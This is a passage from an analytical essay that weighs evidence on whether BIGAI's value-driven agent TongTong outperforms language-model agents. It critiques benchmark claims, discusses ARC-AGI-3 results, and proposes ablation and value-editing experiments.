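Each model controlled a virtual person in a simulated home. For most tasks it received an instruction, three camera views joined into one image, a list of objects with their names, colours and positions, and a menu of actions. Some actions were single movements, such as a step forward, while others combined several, such as walking to a cup and picking it up. The model wrote its reasoning, chose an action and then received a new view.

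The models did best at counting objects and selecting gifts, where they answered in words. They did much worse when they had to move things around, which is a weakness in anything meant to control a household robot. But this could come from poor spatial reasoning or from the difficulty of controlling a body through a menu, and neither has much to do with values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues wanted to test the models alone, so they left out memory systems and other software that developers normally add to an agent. They acknowledge that this may have limited performance. They also assumed, without testing anyone, that people could do the tasks reliably. They didn't make the eight tasks equally hard, so the averages depend partly on which tasks they chose.

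Two parts of the room-tidying task are more relevant to the dispute about motives, because the model gets no instructions in them. In one it should tidy up anyway, and in the other it can explore freely. The study doesn't report separate scores for these parts. Publishing them with TongTong's scores on the same scenes would provide the most direct comparison so far of a value-driven agent with models that supposedly have no motives.

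BIGAI has at least made it easier for others to run such comparisons. In *TongSIM*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator with 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor town, and say its source code is public. In one of their experiments, people and a trained agent had to find and clear up paper balls scattered through several rooms. People succeeded every time, and the agent 60% of the time. It often bumped into obstacles, got stuck in narrow spaces or had trouble moving between rooms. The researchers had set the agent's goal and trained it with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that did poorly in the Minecraft experiment. The result is a baseline for future agents, but it doesn't show whether a value system would help.

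### What BIGAI claims for TongTong

Guangming Online reported in July 2026 that TongTong had the highest overall score in the world in an "authoritative evaluation" and beat GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six subtasks. The article doesn't say who designed or ran the evaluation, when it took place, what the subtasks were or what information each system received. No public report with these details seems to exist, and without the code or data, nobody outside BIGAI can check the result.

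Neither Guangming Online nor BIGAI's website connects the claim with BIGAI's eight household tasks. If those were the tasks, beating GPT-5 on six of them would be modest evidence. A system could do so without scoring above 30 on any of the six. OpenAI's older model o3, which has no separate value system, beats GPT-5 on five of the eight.

The inputs could matter even more than the tasks. The comparison is weak evidence about values if TongTong gets the exact position of every object from the simulator while GPT-5 has to work from pictures, or if TongTong has already practised in similar rooms. By the time of the report, OpenAI had also released newer models than GPT-5, which came out eleven months earlier, in August 2025.

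The other common claim is that TongTong has the abilities of a child of five or six. In the introduction to its interview with Zhu, Tencent Tech says more carefully that some of TongTong's cognitive and behavioural abilities have reached that level by the team's own standard. That qualification matters because a pocket calculator also exceeds a five-year-old in some abilities. The claimed age hasn't risen since version 2.0. To support the claim, researchers would have to give TongTong and a group of children the same tasks and publish all the scores, including those where TongTong did worse.

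The *Science* feature on TongTong doesn't help show that value-driven design works better, because it reports no scores and BIGAI's support for it suggests that it is sponsored content. According to Guangming Online, a BIGAI robot won an event at the World Humanoid Robot Games, which is a more independent sign of success. But the win only shows how well the robot performed in that event, and a robot without a value system could have won it too.

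Zhu considers social intelligence, which includes reading intentions and hidden meanings, to be the last barrier to AGI. According to Tencent Tech, he thinks today's large models have none of it. BIGAI's own ranking gives a less extreme picture. GPT-5 scored 69.1 at selecting gifts, which includes choosing something for a sick friend. BIGAI files this task under object understanding, but picking a suitable present surely requires some idea of what the other person would like. The models scored poorly on the tasks BIGAI classifies as social, though the best still got more than a quarter of the points for setting tables.

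### Language models in unfamiliar places

In his Shanghai speech, Zhu called large language models statistical pattern-matching tools with no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of cause and effect. One way to test this is to give them problems that their training data can't have covered.

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to do so. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of how well machines learn new things, released it in March 2026. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model scored about 0.5% at first. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the games, and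 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model.

It is hard to see how Astra could do this by matching patterns in text, unless pattern matching includes forming ideas about an unfamiliar game, testing them and making a plan. Huxiu's *GPT-6 Is Already So Strong, So Why Do We Still Refuse to Call It AGI?* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Astra invented its own notation in unfamiliar environments, but discarded it afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks. A person who had worked out a good notation would probably reuse it.

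Astra's two scores differed by 37 points even though the model was the same, so the difference came from the software around it. This also matters for BIGAI's ranking, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately removed most such software from the models they tested. Their scores don't show how much better the same models would have done with a good memory system. The ranking contains no models from 2026.

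ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what Zhu cares about. A player has to discover the goal of each game, but the designers chose that goal, so the test doesn't show whether Astra would set itself worthwhile goals. The games need no physical skill, since the player only selects actions on a screen. They don't involve other people, so a player never has to decide whether to interrupt someone, keep a secret or refuse a child's request for scissors.

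SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that evaluates AI models, ranks them as "brains" for robots. Its tests cover planning long tasks, predicting physical events and safety, and use both real machines and simulations. *Robot Brain Rankings Announced* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came first and Gemini 3.8 Flash second. These results make it harder to argue that language models know only words. But the ranking only compares models with each other, so the top one could still be a mediocre robot brain, and SuperCLUE gave the models their tasks.

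The evidence on judgement is less favourable. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. The shop opened well before Astra's release, so this mainly tested an earlier model. It is also only one shop, and many shops with human managers lose money too. Still, a manager has to balance the staff's wishes against the rent, and an explicit value system should help with that kind of conflict.

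Some researchers think that today's models have already reached general intelligence. A report in *Nature* argued this early in 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *It Passed the Turing Test, but Does AI Need to Think Like a Person?* (2026) summarises it. The report answers the objection that language models have no model of the world by arguing that they can predict what would happen if someone dropped a glass or a pillow on a tiled floor. It also rejects the objection that they have no body, on the grounds that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to them only by radio.

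The glass example is only a partial answer to Zhu's point about cause and effect, because many texts describe broken glasses. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence. The alien example is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as requiring a body, but it doesn't help with the practical question, since an alien on the radio can't see that a cup is about to fall off Ana's table.

The two sides have therefore mostly tested different things. Language models have done well at reaching goals that other people set, even when they have to discover the goal first. Zhu's main claim is that agents with their own values are better at finding goals. The closest thing to evidence for this is World Journal's account of TongTong ranking its own tasks, but nobody has published a comparison with an agent doing the same job without a value system.

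### The missing experiments

The experiments with Shapiro's simulated drivers, the CVA agent and the robot arms all used explicit values, but none tested whether an agent with its own values finds better things to do.

An ablation of TongTong's value module would test this directly. Researchers would put three versions of TongTong into homes it had never seen. The first would be complete, and the second would have a standing instruction, such as "keep this home safe and comfortable", in place of the module. The third would keep the module but with its values shuffled, so that the weight for safety might go to reputation. The shuffled version is necessary because removing a part can break a system built around it, and the researchers might mistake that damage for proof that values matter.

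In each home, testers would hide a problem, such as a running tap or a glass at the edge of a table. They would count how many problems each version dealt with and how often it interfered with things people had left that way on purpose. Judges wouldn't know which version they were watching. If the complete version beat both of the others, that would be good evidence for Zhu's view that an agent needs its own values. If the standing instruction worked as well as the complete version, the module would be unnecessary for this purpose. If the shuffled version did as well, TongTong would benefit from being active, but the content of its values wouldn't matter.

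The experiment would need many homes. Suppose the complete version deals with 60% of the problems and the version with the standing instruction deals with 50%. With 20 homes for each version, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 16 percentage points, which is more than the real gap of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 385 homes for each version. A simulator can generate that many, but a stage demonstration shows only one.

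A fair comparison with a language-model agent is harder because the language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. The agents can have the same cameras, actions, memory and time limit, and either all or none of them should get a list of objects from the simulator. To equalize the data, researchers could use the same trained language model in every agent and give all of them the same extra practice. They could then build four agents by pairing either BIGAI's cognitive architecture or an ordinary agent program with either a value module or a standing instruction. Each agent should get the same computing power for practice and for each decision.

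This design would separate two claims that Zhu usually makes together. If the value module helped under both architectures, that would support explicit values. If BIGAI's architecture helped with or without the module, that would support the C in the (C, U, V) framework but not the V. If the ordinary program with a single instruction did as well as the rest, that would favour the data-driven side. The researchers could also vary the amount of practice. If the value module helped only when practice was scarce, that would support "small data for big tasks". If its advantage grew with practice, that would count against the expectation that data will replace built-in structure.

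Outsiders should run both experiments. Zhu and his colleagues designed the test, built the simulator, developed TongTong and announced its results. Even a careful team that knows what its agent can do will tend to think of scenes that suit it. BIGAI could give an independent group a fixed copy of TongTong, and the group could write new scenes and keep them secret until the test. Some scenes should be in a simulator that BIGAI didn't build, such as Habitat or OmniGibson. If TongTong kept its lead there, familiarity with its own simulator couldn't explain the lead. If it didn't, the new graphics might have confused its vision even though its value module was sound. The outsiders could check this by giving all the agents the same list of objects and running the test again.

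The agents should also be tested on conflicts between values that their designers didn't prepare them for. Ten values make 45 pairs, so the designers could train and adjust their agents on 30 pairs, and the outsiders could test them on the other 15. For instance, an agent might have been trained on privacy and on safety, but not on a case where they conflict, such as when Ben asks it not to tell anyone that he has stopped taking his heart medicine. The language model's training data will include many such dilemmas, so the outsiders should invent unusual ones.

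To decide what counts as a good answer, the outsiders could ask a large and varied group of people beforehand. Where nearly everyone agreed, they would count how often each agent gave the accepted answer. Where people were divided, they would check only whether the agent answered consistently when the names, the room and the wording changed. The results would favor explicit values if the value-driven agent did as well on the new pairs as on the old ones and was more consistent than the language model. It would count in favor of data-driven design if the language model gave the accepted answer more often. One agent may well be more consistent and the other more often right, and people would then have to decide which they cared about more.

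Finally, researchers should edit a value and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as they predicted. Suppose an agent multiplies the risk that moving an object would remove by the weight it gives to safety, and moves the object if the result is greater than the effort. Moving any object takes 4 points of effort. Moving the glass removes 3 points of risk, and moving a paper cup removes 1.

| Weight on safety | Glass: benefit of moving it | Paper cup: benefit of moving it | Prediction |
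|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Leaves both |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Moves only the glass |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | Moves both |

An engineer who raises the weight from 1 to 2 can therefore predict that the agent will start to move the glass, leave the paper cup alone and keep washing the dishes. The researchers would write down many predictions like this, make the edits and count how many came true. They would do the same with a language-model agent by changing a sentence in its instructions to say that safety matters twice as much. If the predictions were much more accurate for the value module, this would strongly support Zhu's argument that explicit values make an agent easier to control. If they were equally accurate for both, a sentence in a prompt would offer the same control with much less engineering. If the agent with the module began to move every cup in the house or stopped washing the dishes,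 the label "safety" would be misleading.

The researchers should repeat the test after the agent has learned from a few more weeks of experience, in case the edit has worn off.
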